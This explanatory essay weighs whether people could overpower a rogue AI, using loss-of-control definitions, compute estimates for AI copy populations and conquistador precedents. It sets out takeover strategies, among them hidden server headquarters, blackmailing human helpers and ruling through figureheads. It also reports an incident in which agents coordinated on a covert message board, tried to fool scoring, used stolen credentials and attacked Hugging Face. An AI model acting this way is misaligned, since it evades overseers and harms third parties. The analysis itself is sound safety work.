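# Could an organised human population overpower an AI that controls infrastructure and robots?

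## What it would take for people to overpower an AI

AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it, includes the balance of power between people and machines. One question is whether, in an open conflict, a large, organised population could take back power grids, factories, robots and public institutions from an AI that was using them against people's wishes. The underlying worry is an old one, raised by Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and recent gains in what AI can do have revived it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

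The opponent in this question is a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts against the intentions of its developers and users and outside human control. It might be one program or a great many running copies working together. To overpower it, people must take back lasting control of the physical and political means by which it enforces its decisions, despite its resistance. A blackout that stops a data centre for an afternoon doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a government recapturing its power stations while its army still obeys the AI. People need not delete every copy, because a stored copy with no machines or followers can't enforce any decisions.

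### Defeat, loss of control and extinction

Writers on the subject use several terms loosely to describe an AI winning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom", the word insiders use when they put odds on catastrophe, means literal extinction to some but also includes the collapse of civilisation for others. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses "defeat" more narrowly, to mean that everyone is killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Karnofsky expressly excludes subtler harms such as manipulation.

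"Loss of control" is the broadest term, and the one that governments and official reports prefer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies it when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if the loss is not permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stricter and requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for emergency response on the difference between those two outcomes. Whether people could overpower an AI determines which of the two applies. The loss was costly if they could, however difficult it was, and a takeover if they could not. A takeover means that an AI, or many AIs acting together, has gained control over humanity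 that people cannot reverse.

A takeover need not kill everyone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considers it plausible that AIs could hold firm control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Causing extinction is a separate and harder task, as a scientist at the RAND Corporation argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Researchers have poorly described the wide range of outcomes between a contained disaster and extinction, in which many people are alive but no longer in charge. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by their severity and by how hard they would be to stop. They sorted these into "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable but perhaps with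 great difficulty) and "strict" loss of control (permanent and as severe as possible, such as extinction). They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to place, though it is what a population fighting a rogue AI would be trying to prevent or undo.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between AI systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively cede it. A contest of strength would be against an AI that actively undermines control, but control that people had already ceded would still affect it. If a society has spent years handing decisions to AI, the AI may already run the offices people would need to organise a fight.

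Asking who would win assumes that the AI is hostile, and the answer doesn't show how likely a fight is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets three conditions for an active loss of control: AI systems must have the capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do harm. The question takes the second condition as given. Karnofsky's essay does the same, starting from the premise that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that band together to overthrow them. Experts disagree sharply about whether that will ever happen, and some find it implausible.

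### What it means to control a power station

Cyber-physical systems are equipment that software can move or switch, such as robots, vehicles, pumps and substations. An AI could control them at three levels. With software access, it can send commands to systems that people still staff. Under partial automation, machines do most of the work and a few people remain to check and repair them. Under full automation, a complete industrial base, from the mines to the chip factories, runs with nobody in it.

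In December 2025, saboteurs attacked Poland's energy sector through computer networks. At one target, a combined heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents, they shut down the steam turbine and the system that treats process water, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The plant's operators responded promptly, the outage was short, and the heating never failed. A rogue AI with the same access would also have had to contend with a crew that knew the plant and could restore it.

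In the same campaign, the saboteurs struck at least 30 wind and solar farms with no crew on site. These farms feed the grid through substations that companies usually manage remotely. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* found that grid operators lost contact with the farms, though the turbines and panels kept generating. The intruders had enough access to threaten generation as well. By CERT Polska's analysis, losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid, but 30 is a small number. Someone has to travel to an unstaffed substation to replace a ruined controller, so repairs would take a long time if an AI damaged thousands of controllers in one morning.

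The gas-fired plant at Leipheim in Bavaria, which can produce 300 megawatts, is partly automated. Three people work there. Siemens Energy's *LEAG's bnBm in Leipheim, Germany* describes one of them on a morning shift, checking pumps and cooling systems and calling a centre in Erlangen if a temperature is off. The plant's operators work from a control centre 150 kilometres away, according to Power Magazine's *Autonomous Power Generation*, an article sponsored by Siemens Energy. The same article describes a Volkswagen power plant that can run for up to 72 hours with no operators on site. The Chinese energy company Huaneng says it has gone further. CGTN's *China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (2025) reports that software at a Shanghai gas plant handles everything from start-up to shutdown without human intervention. All these claims come from owners and vendors, and none covers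 repairs.

An AI that seized the remote centre would be running the Leipheim plant and could generate power until something broke. The three technicians could probably still stop the plant by hand, but they would find it much harder to run without the centre.

How soon an AI would need human help depends on the power plant. Arkansas Nuclear One, a station with two reactors, has more than 1,100 staff, and Entergy's *ANO Begins Scheduled Refueling Outage, Boosting Economy with 1,300 Additional Workers* reports that 1,300 contract workers joined them for a single refuelling. A reactor needs refuelling every 18 to 24 months. *Optimizing nuclear plant outages* (Mandelli, St. Germain and colleagues, 2025) puts the work at tens of thousands of activities, usually completed within three to four weeks. An AI that drove the workforce out of such a station would therefore have at most two years of electricity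 before it needed a large number of specialists to cooperate with it.

Under full automation, robots would do that work, and other robots would make the spare parts and mine the metal for them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra calls AIs with such a base "self-sufficient", meaning they would need no "cognitive or physical inputs from human labor". People could not then shut down a power station by going on strike, because robots would run it. They would have to capture or destroy the station, and if they destroyed it, the AI could build another.

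Every country would have a mix of automation levels. Its grid might contain staffed plants, remote substations and a few sites that run themselves. The AI would be only as independent of people as the least automated link it cannot do without. A power station full of robots still depends on people if human crews work the gas field that supplies it.

### Force, coordination, dependence and institutions

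History has no exact precedent for a conflict between people and an AI that controls infrastructure and robots. An AI could copy itself, which Spanish soldiers in Mexico could not do. It would also need electricity that people might be able to switch off, a weakness no colonial administration had. Past conflicts are still useful if we compare them with this one on four separate tests: force, coordination, dependence and institutions.

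Force depends on numbers and weapons. The human side includes soldiers, police and anyone who can reach a circuit breaker, while the AI's side includes its running copies and whatever machines they can direct. Copies cannot hold a building without machines, so robots and drones matter a great deal, although Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could still win by outnumbering them.

People would have to coordinate to benefit from their numbers. Millions of people have no advantage over a small garrison if they arrive a few hundred at a time. Karnofsky likens an AI revolt to a human revolution, in which rebels avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to act together. The comparison applies equally to people rising against an AI. AI systems would have to coordinate too, and if those from rival developers fail to, people may have some of them as allies. But agents from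 a single developer have already coordinated without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a hack lasting several days that OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's own summary (2026).

Dependence is how badly one side suffers when the other stops supplying labour, power, food or data. People and the AI can each depend on the other. If the Polish authorities had needed to shut the heating plant to cut off a rogue AI, they would also have cut off heat to 50,000 residents in a month of snowstorms. How soon the harm comes matters as much as how severe it is. A gas plant may run for three days without operators and a reactor for many months without refuelling, while a city without heat or water is in trouble almost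 at once. The side that can wait longer has the better position, even if it appears weaker.

The test of institutions is whose orders people obey. An AI with hardly any robots can still enforce its decisions if the police carry them out. Defection, when soldiers, police, officials or workers refuse to serve the side that commands them, can therefore decide a conflict that weapons have not. People can defect from the AI's side or to it. Karnofsky expects that AIs could recruit human helpers through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later. They could also run their servers on property that officially belongs to those helpers, so the authorities would struggle to notice the threat or respond to it. The technicians at Leipheim face a simpler version of the problem. They take advice by telephone from a centre 150 kilometres away, and they would need to know if whoever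 was advising them had changed sides.

### The position in December 2026

AI is far stronger in software than in the physical world. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI systems complete about half the time. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by the spring of 2026, according to Clark's *Import AI 455* (2026). General-purpose robots are still few. About five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but most do a fixed job in a fixed place. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) puts humanoid shipments in the first half of the year at nearly 25,000, while an industry report covered in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) puts them at more than 40,000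 from China alone. One humanoid demonstrated at a trade show that it could inspect a power facility. People still maintain the data centres and the grids. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that removing humans would cut output by 100 per cent in every major sector, with combine harvesters, for example, sitting idle.

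## The argument that AIs could outnumber humanity

The older argument that an AI could defeat humanity assumes a machine far cleverer than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers", able to improve itself, break into software across the world, manipulate people and invent cheap weapons that could beat any army. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs could defeat humanity without any of these abilities. He based his argument, in a 2022 Cold Takes essay, on the AIs' numbers and resources.

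The argument assumes a developer has trained an AI to do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the developer afterwards has enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Some copies trade on markets or write software, and use their earnings to rent hardware for more copies. Others study how to fit more copies onto the same machines. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions, and that their "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one. If they joined forces against people, they would have the skills and wealth of a very large hostile country. They would lack only bodies and territory, and they could use their wealth to get both.

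### Counting the copies

Karnofsky took the numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing power an AI would need by comparing it with the brain. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that one trained copy would use 10¹⁴ operations per second. The size of the population follows from a division:

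copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used to train the AI could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population of five billion (Karnofsky gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent) and over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

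Both inputs were guesses about a machine that Karnofsky placed around 2036. He assumed that running it would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that training it would take about ten times more than Cotra's central estimate of what would be available by then. The population depends only on the ratio between the two, so a tenfold error in either one changes the population tenfold. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would have produced an even larger population, though at a later date.

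Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI development, gives data on how Anthropic's models have improved. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This is ten thousand times less than Karnofsky assumed. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply to that post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

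Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the running cost has to be assumed:

- The model uses 100 billion of its internal parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes.
- Each parameter costs two operations per token, which is the usual rule of thumb.
- A copy writes 50 tokens a second.

One copy then uses 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure. At that rate, a training budget of 10²⁶ operations would be enough to run about 320,000 copies for a year.

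A year is an arbitrary period, however. If the developer trained the model in 90 days, the same machines could do that much computing again every 90 days, so they could run about four times as many copies at once for as long as they had power.

| Assumptions | Training compute (operations) | Compute per copy (operations per second) | Copies for one year | Copies at once, after 90 days' training |
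|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's, for about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 1.3 billion |
| 2026 training, Karnofsky's running cost | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 32,000 | 130,000 |
| 2026 training, lower running cost | 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 320,000 | 1.3 million |

On these figures, the machines used to train a typical 2026 model could run about as many copies of it as a large city has people. A smaller training budget doesn't make people safer, because it means that a very capable AI can arrive when the world already has far more hardware than its training needed. Suppose that a chip of the Nvidia H100 class can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and that software achieves 30 per cent of that. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations then needs about 43,000 chips. Running 300 million copies would take about ten million chips, but companies have already installed millions of them. To use them, an AI would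 have to rent them or break into them.

Karnofsky considered a world like this, in which people run few AIs but own plenty of computers, and described it with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI that escaped onto enough servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more servers. backslashN concludes from Anthropic's figure that many proposed AI treaties, which would have inspectors watch the largest computing clusters, would miss a dangerous system trained on a small one.

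Prices give a rough idea of how fast such a population could pay for its own growth. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) prices the model, from September, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A copy writing 50 tokens a second continuously would cost about $24,000 a year. Reading ten times as much as it wrote would add $47,000. Any copy that earned more than $71,000 a year could therefore pay for another one at retail prices. But 300 million copies would cost about $21 trillion a year, a sizeable share of world output, so the population could not grow that large unless running costs fell or the copies got hardware without paying for it.

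### A country of geniuses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument with fewer but much more capable AIs in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and take ten actions for every one that other countries take. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

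Amodei expects that the hardware used to train such a model could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The estimate above of 1.3 million copies is not far below that. A copy can work all 8,766 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. If each copy also did ten times as much per hour as a person, 1.3 million copies would do the work of 57 million people. That assumption is generous for the models of 2026, which in the spring still failed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. But the number of copies can greatly understate how much work they do.

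The country of geniuses could divide its effort among hacking, research on physical technology, building relationships and statecraft. Amodei thinks it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to, so he and Karnofsky agree that the AIs would probably win a fight. But Amodei doubts whether they would choose to start one. He rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AIs seek power, and rates humanity's chances as good if people act decisively beforehand.

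### Why copies might act together

A million AI copies would be no more dangerous than a million separate hackers unless they cooperated. Human rebels have to find one another, learn whom to trust and persuade people to take risks for a result that others will enjoy. Copies of one model could find all of this easier. They have the same training, so if a goal leads one of them to rebel, the others probably share it, and each can guess fairly well what another would do. They can exchange long messages in seconds, and Karnofsky suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. A copy might also accept being shut down if the others would keep pursuing its goal.

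The copies' similarity is also a weakness, because they are all likely to make the same mistakes. Their goals may still differ in practice. An agent working on its own assignment may have no reason to help with another agent's, or may compete with it for the same machines. Developers can keep agents apart and monitor what they write. Models from rival companies are trained differently and have less reason to trust one another.

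In July 2026 OpenAI unintentionally tested some of this. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep each one isolated. A flaw in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found traces of other agents in a shared software store, and turned the store into a message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

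The agents organised themselves quickly. One became the main coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments passed parts of the work to others. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had worked on something traceable to the coordinator. The agents agreed on signals for claiming, pausing or vetoing work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results so that others could learn from them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Human movements find it hard to get people to make such sacrifices.

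On 11 July the agents found a way into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and hundreds dropped their other projects to help with the attack. About 700 took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their "peers". At least one refused. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong quote the reasoning in which it called the attack malicious and something to avoid. They also point out that an agent that helped start the attack vetoed a plan to deceive people as part of it.

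The agents did not achieve their aim during the period the investigators studied. They worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but then spent days looking for a way to fool the scoring program, which they assumed would read their records and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and having hundreds of agents did not correct the mistake. The agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why the runs had stopped.

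The incident is good evidence that AI agents can find each other, divide up work and accept losses for a group without being told to, but much weaker evidence that they would unite against people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they tampered with their records to fool a scoring program. They all came from one developer and had similar tasks, so helping the group usually meant helping themselves. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

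Monitoring the agents was difficult. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing. Some of these AI reviewers were lenient. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes a case where an agent used stolen credentials and disguised what it was doing. An AI reviewer suggested that an earlier review might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the action. If people can follow a large group of AIs only with the help of similar AIs, they may not learn of a conspiracy in time.

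### Bodies, plugs, rivals and warnings

Amodei thinks the best counterargument is that AIs lack bodies, but answers that they could seize existing robotic equipment, such as self-driving cars. They could also speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots themselves. They may not need robots, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met, and an AI could pay people to work for it. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who attack Earth using only the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about them.

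These replies show that AIs without bodies could do great harm, but they don't show that the AIs could keep control of what they seized. A hijacked car can block a road, but it can't repair a transformer or keep a crowd out of a substation.

People could also cut the power, which Karnofsky concedes would make things harder for the AIs. If everyone realised early that the AIs were hostile, people could attack or switch off the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore have to behave well until they had what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without being shut down. It might be underground, or inside a company's data centre that still appeared to be operating normally. In time it might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

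AI agents were not close to this in early 2026. METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. It found that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust against people trying to shut them down, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The assessment predates the July attack and the models released since then. Shutting AIs down would also become more damaging over time. If people had to switch off every AI they suspected, they would lose workers and robots that their economy had come to depend on, while the AIs' headquarters would keep its own workers and robots.

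Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AIs, which will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that people don't, because the contest is then between all the AIs and all the people. Amodei says this could happen because developers use similar training methods, which could fail in the same way everywhere, and because most AIs may descend from a handful of base models. Even a small minority of hostile AIs could win if it had weapons much easier to use than to defend against.

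This is the weakest part of Karnofsky's reply, because he assumes the cooperation that is in dispute. The agents in July were all OpenAI's. It would be far harder for the AIs of competing companies or hostile governments to trust each other enough to rebel together, and any one of them could report the plot. Similar training makes it more likely that they would all go wrong, but they would not necessarily share the same goals.

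Karnofsky thinks there would probably be warnings before an AI revolt, such as AIs caught stealing or lying. But a few scattered incidents would not make the world give up AI, and open revolt could follow them quickly, as in human revolutions. Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last one we get. The response to the attack shows that people can withdraw one model after a warning and still depend on others just as much. OpenAI deactivated the internal model that was mainly responsible and closed it off even to its own researchers. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, remained in use, and Wijk and colleagues relied on it to analyse the transcripts.

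### Whether intelligence turns into power

Some sceptics accept that AIs may become very capable and numerous but doubt that this would let them take control. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that humans came to dominate other animals by sharing knowledge, cooperating and building on the tools of earlier generations, not through individual intelligence. An AI could therefore surpass any single person without surpassing humanity. It would have to beat organised people with all their existing tools, including AI systems that still obey them. Grace also sees no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence must outweigh other advantages, and people start with nearly all the property, weapons and legal authority.

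Grace also compares AIs with corporations. A large company can do far more than any individual and often pursues aims that most people don't share, yet companies have not taken over the world. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company is made of employees who can refuse an order or resign, and a company staffed by copies of one AI might not have that safeguard.

Karnofsky's argument avoids part of this criticism because it relies on many AIs cooperating rather than on a single brilliant one. A billion copies could share knowledge and build on each other's work, as people do. But they would still have to use that work to build factories and weapons and to make people obey them. Amodei accepts that even very fast AIs may have to wait for physical processes to finish. A thousand copies could design a turbine in an afternoon, but casting the metal would take as long as it does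 now, and they would have to cast it again if the design was wrong.

The July attack offers some support to both sides. The agents broke into a well-known company within three days of setting up a message board, so their software skills got them access very quickly. But they failed to get the test scores they wanted, because they were wrong about how OpenAI had set up the scoring and could not have found this out by reasoning. An AI fighting a human population would face many more unknowns of this kind, such as which officers will obey an order and whether a captured power station will still be running next week.

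## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

In the sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards marched into the Aztec and Inca empires knowing very little about them, and within a few years both empires had collapsed. In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, that an AI could take over the world with far less power than most people assume. Historians have largely abandoned the story that a few hundred men won alone, and their corrections change what the conquests imply about AI.

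### Tenochtitlan, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed near Veracruz on 22 April 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. They had 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000.

In September the Spaniards reached Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztec empire for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards at first, then joined them. They contributed tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, knowledge of the land and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe place to retreat to, according to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021).

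By the traditional account, Cortés then entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated this force and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and the city rose against them. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night, with heavy losses, and took refuge in Tlaxcala.

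The Spaniards returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 of their own men and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, by Kokotajlo's estimate. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, published by Oxford University Press, the historian Matthew Restall estimates that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the attackers. Most of the others were Nahuas, who shared a language with the Aztecs, and many had been Aztec subjects until recently.

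These allies joined or left depending on how they judged the Spaniards' chances. At the end of June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, roughly a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allied warriors then went home. In July, when hunger and smallpox had weakened the defenders and driven them back into one district, the allies returned in large numbers for the final assault. The last emperor surrendered on 13 August 1521.

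The surrender did not give Spain control of Mexico. Restall argues that two indigenous city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were better placed to dominate the region than the thousand Spaniards. Spanish captains fought in and around the former empire for another 26 years, always alongside a larger number of indigenous soldiers.

### Cajamarca and Cusco, 1532 to 1537

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men. According to Wiener's interview *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, the empire had about 10 million people. It had just been through an epidemic and a civil war. Atahualpa, who had won the war, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca, and his attendants came unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed many of them and took Atahualpa prisoner. His armies held back for fear he would be killed, and for months his officials carried out orders that suited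 his captors. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver, had Atahualpa killed anyway, and occupied the capital, Cusco, in November 1533.

Pizarro then needed an emperor whom people would obey. He recognised Manco Inca, a half-brother of Atahualpa, as emperor in exchange for help against an Inca general who was still fighting, as the Real Academia de la Historia's *Manco Inca Yupanqui* records. The Spaniards treated Manco badly, and in 1536 he tricked them into letting him leave the city. He then secretly assembled an army of 100,000 to 200,000, according to an excerpt by the writer Kim MacQuarrie published by HistoryNet. Other estimates go as low as 40,000.

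Manco's rebellion is the closest parallel to people rising against an AI, because his side was trying to take back control it had already lost. It had surprise and numbers, and its leaders knew how the Spaniards fought. The garrison had 196 Spaniards, 86 of them on horseback, with some African slaves and about 500 Chachapoya and Cañari warriors. In other accounts, it had several thousand indigenous allies.

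Manco's best chance came before the siege began. Seventy horsemen had ridden off to look for him, leaving 126 men and ten horses in the city just as Inca troops appeared on the surrounding hills. MacQuarrie thinks an attack at that moment would probably have succeeded. The high priest urged Manco to attack immediately, but Manco waited weeks for every contingent to arrive because he wanted an army too large for any cavalry to defeat.

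The Incas attacked on 6 May 1536. They heated stones in fires, wrapped them in cotton and slung them onto the thatched roofs, and most of the city burned. The Spaniards held out in two large stone buildings near the main square. The besiegers soon learned to counter the horses by digging pits, flooding fields, barricading streets and throwing weighted cords that tangled the animals' legs. In one narrow street they pushed a wall onto charging cavalry, and only the garrison's indigenous allies saved the stunned riders.

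The Incas were reluctant to fight at night, so the Spaniards attacked Sacsayhuaman, the fortress above the city, after dark. The fortress had no source of water, and after two days of fighting the defenders had also run out of stones and arrows. By the time it fell, the Incas had lost perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 men in the rebellion, while the Spanish side had lost about 35 Spaniards, two African slaves and an unknown number of allies.

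Manco's forces later repelled a Spanish attack on his headquarters and destroyed four columns of reinforcements, but they never retook Cusco. Most of his soldiers were farmers and herders serving temporarily, and their morale sank as the months passed. The city held out until reinforcements arrived from across the Americas, as Cartwright writes in *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (2022). Manco gave up the siege after ten months and withdrew to the mountains, where an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

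### The argument from precedent

Kokotajlo was replying to people such as Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In his summary, they claimed that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else put together. On this view, an AI that starts in a single laboratory would need almost magical technology, or have to grow much faster than everything around it for a long time. A related argument is that China can't conquer the world, even though it is far more capable than any individual.

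The conquistadors had no such advantage. Kokotajlo says that, judging only by their equipment, he would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, yet they defeated empires about 10,000 times larger. They knew little about the country and fought each other during the conquests. Pizarro's men fought a civil war before the conquest of Peru was complete. This infighting weakens the hope that rival AIs would keep each other in check, since people might lose to several AIs even while those AIs were competing.

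In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk later that year, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. In his view, a conqueror wins one fight, gains allies from it, and uses them in the next, so he need not defeat every rival at once. Some rivals join him without a fight because he looks likely to win, which makes him even more likely to win.

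One listener asked why no empire has covered the world if each conquest makes the next easier. Another replied that large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, soon split in a war of succession. Kokotajlo's explanation was that communication gets harder over long distances, and that rulers are less united when their enemies are weak and far away. Distance would matter much less to copies of an AI, though they might still come into conflict over what to do with their conquests.

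A small group can therefore win without starting out with most of the power. But Cortés, who began with a tiny share of the power in Mexico, had to join a coalition with a very large share of it before he could win. The army that took Tenochtitlan was roughly as large as the army defending the city, and may have been larger. Cusco is better evidence that a small force can hold out against a much larger one, although its garrison eventually needed relief.

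### Horses, hostages and experience

Horses were probably the Spaniards' most important weapon. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo ranked them first after reading the histories, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He also wrote that the 13 small warships the Spaniards built for the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory there. These advantages did not make the Spaniards invulnerable. Many swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' quilted cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

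A military historian quoted in the discussion of the AI Impacts post thinks Kokotajlo underrates the gap in military technology. He thinks indigenous armies were thousands of years behind, and that even a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. The losses at Cusco support his view. But the Spanish garrison there survived partly because indigenous fighters rescued its cavalry. R. Alan Covey's recent history of the conquest also gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

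Seizing a ruler worked best where many people obeyed one person. At Cajamarca it paralysed an army that could have destroyed the Spaniards. In Mexico its effect is less certain. Restall doubts that Moctezuma was seized at all, and according to a review of his later work in Not Even Past, Moctezuma "was no one's puppet". Ruling through someone else was also risky. Because the Spaniards had left the office of emperor in place, Manco could use it to raise an army against them. An AI that governed through a human president would run the same risk, unless it could read the president's messages.

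Experience also helped the Spaniards. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks this explains several of the Incas' mistakes, such as letting the Spaniards pass their forts and continuing to obey a captive emperor. People today are better informed than Atahualpa was, because they can read about the conquistadors and about attacks by AI agents. An AI would have read the same accounts, but it could not have practised taking over a world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this lack of practice.

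### The dispute over smallpox

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, which was disease. Indigenous Americans had no immunity to the diseases Europeans carried, which by some estimates killed 90 to 95 per cent of them after contact. Barnett pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people already had immunity to European diseases, until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no more advanced than the Aztecs or Incas. If smallpox destroyed the empires, we learn little from the conquests about clever strategists with slightly better weapons, and we should worry instead about an AI that engineers a pandemic.

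Kokotajlo's answer relied partly on the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized several ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He fought states that had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Like Cortés, he needed local allies, but he did not benefit from an epidemic.

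Barnett replied that Albuquerque took trading ports, not whole civilisations. Another reader credited Albuquerque's success to ships that could sail against the monsoon winds, and the military historian considered Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in those waters. A small force that controlled the sea could choose where to fight and then sail away. The campaigns show that a few men could win without help from disease, but not that they could have ruled India.

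Kokotajlo also replied that if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have beaten opponents 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000. Barnett thought that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its commanders, its harvests and its ability to act together, so its power falls by much more than nine-tenths. The disagreement is about how much of an empire's strength comes from its organisation. Both men used figures below 90 per cent for the first epidemics. Barnett cited a death rate of 40 per cent among the Aztecs, and Kokotajlo recalled a loss of about half.

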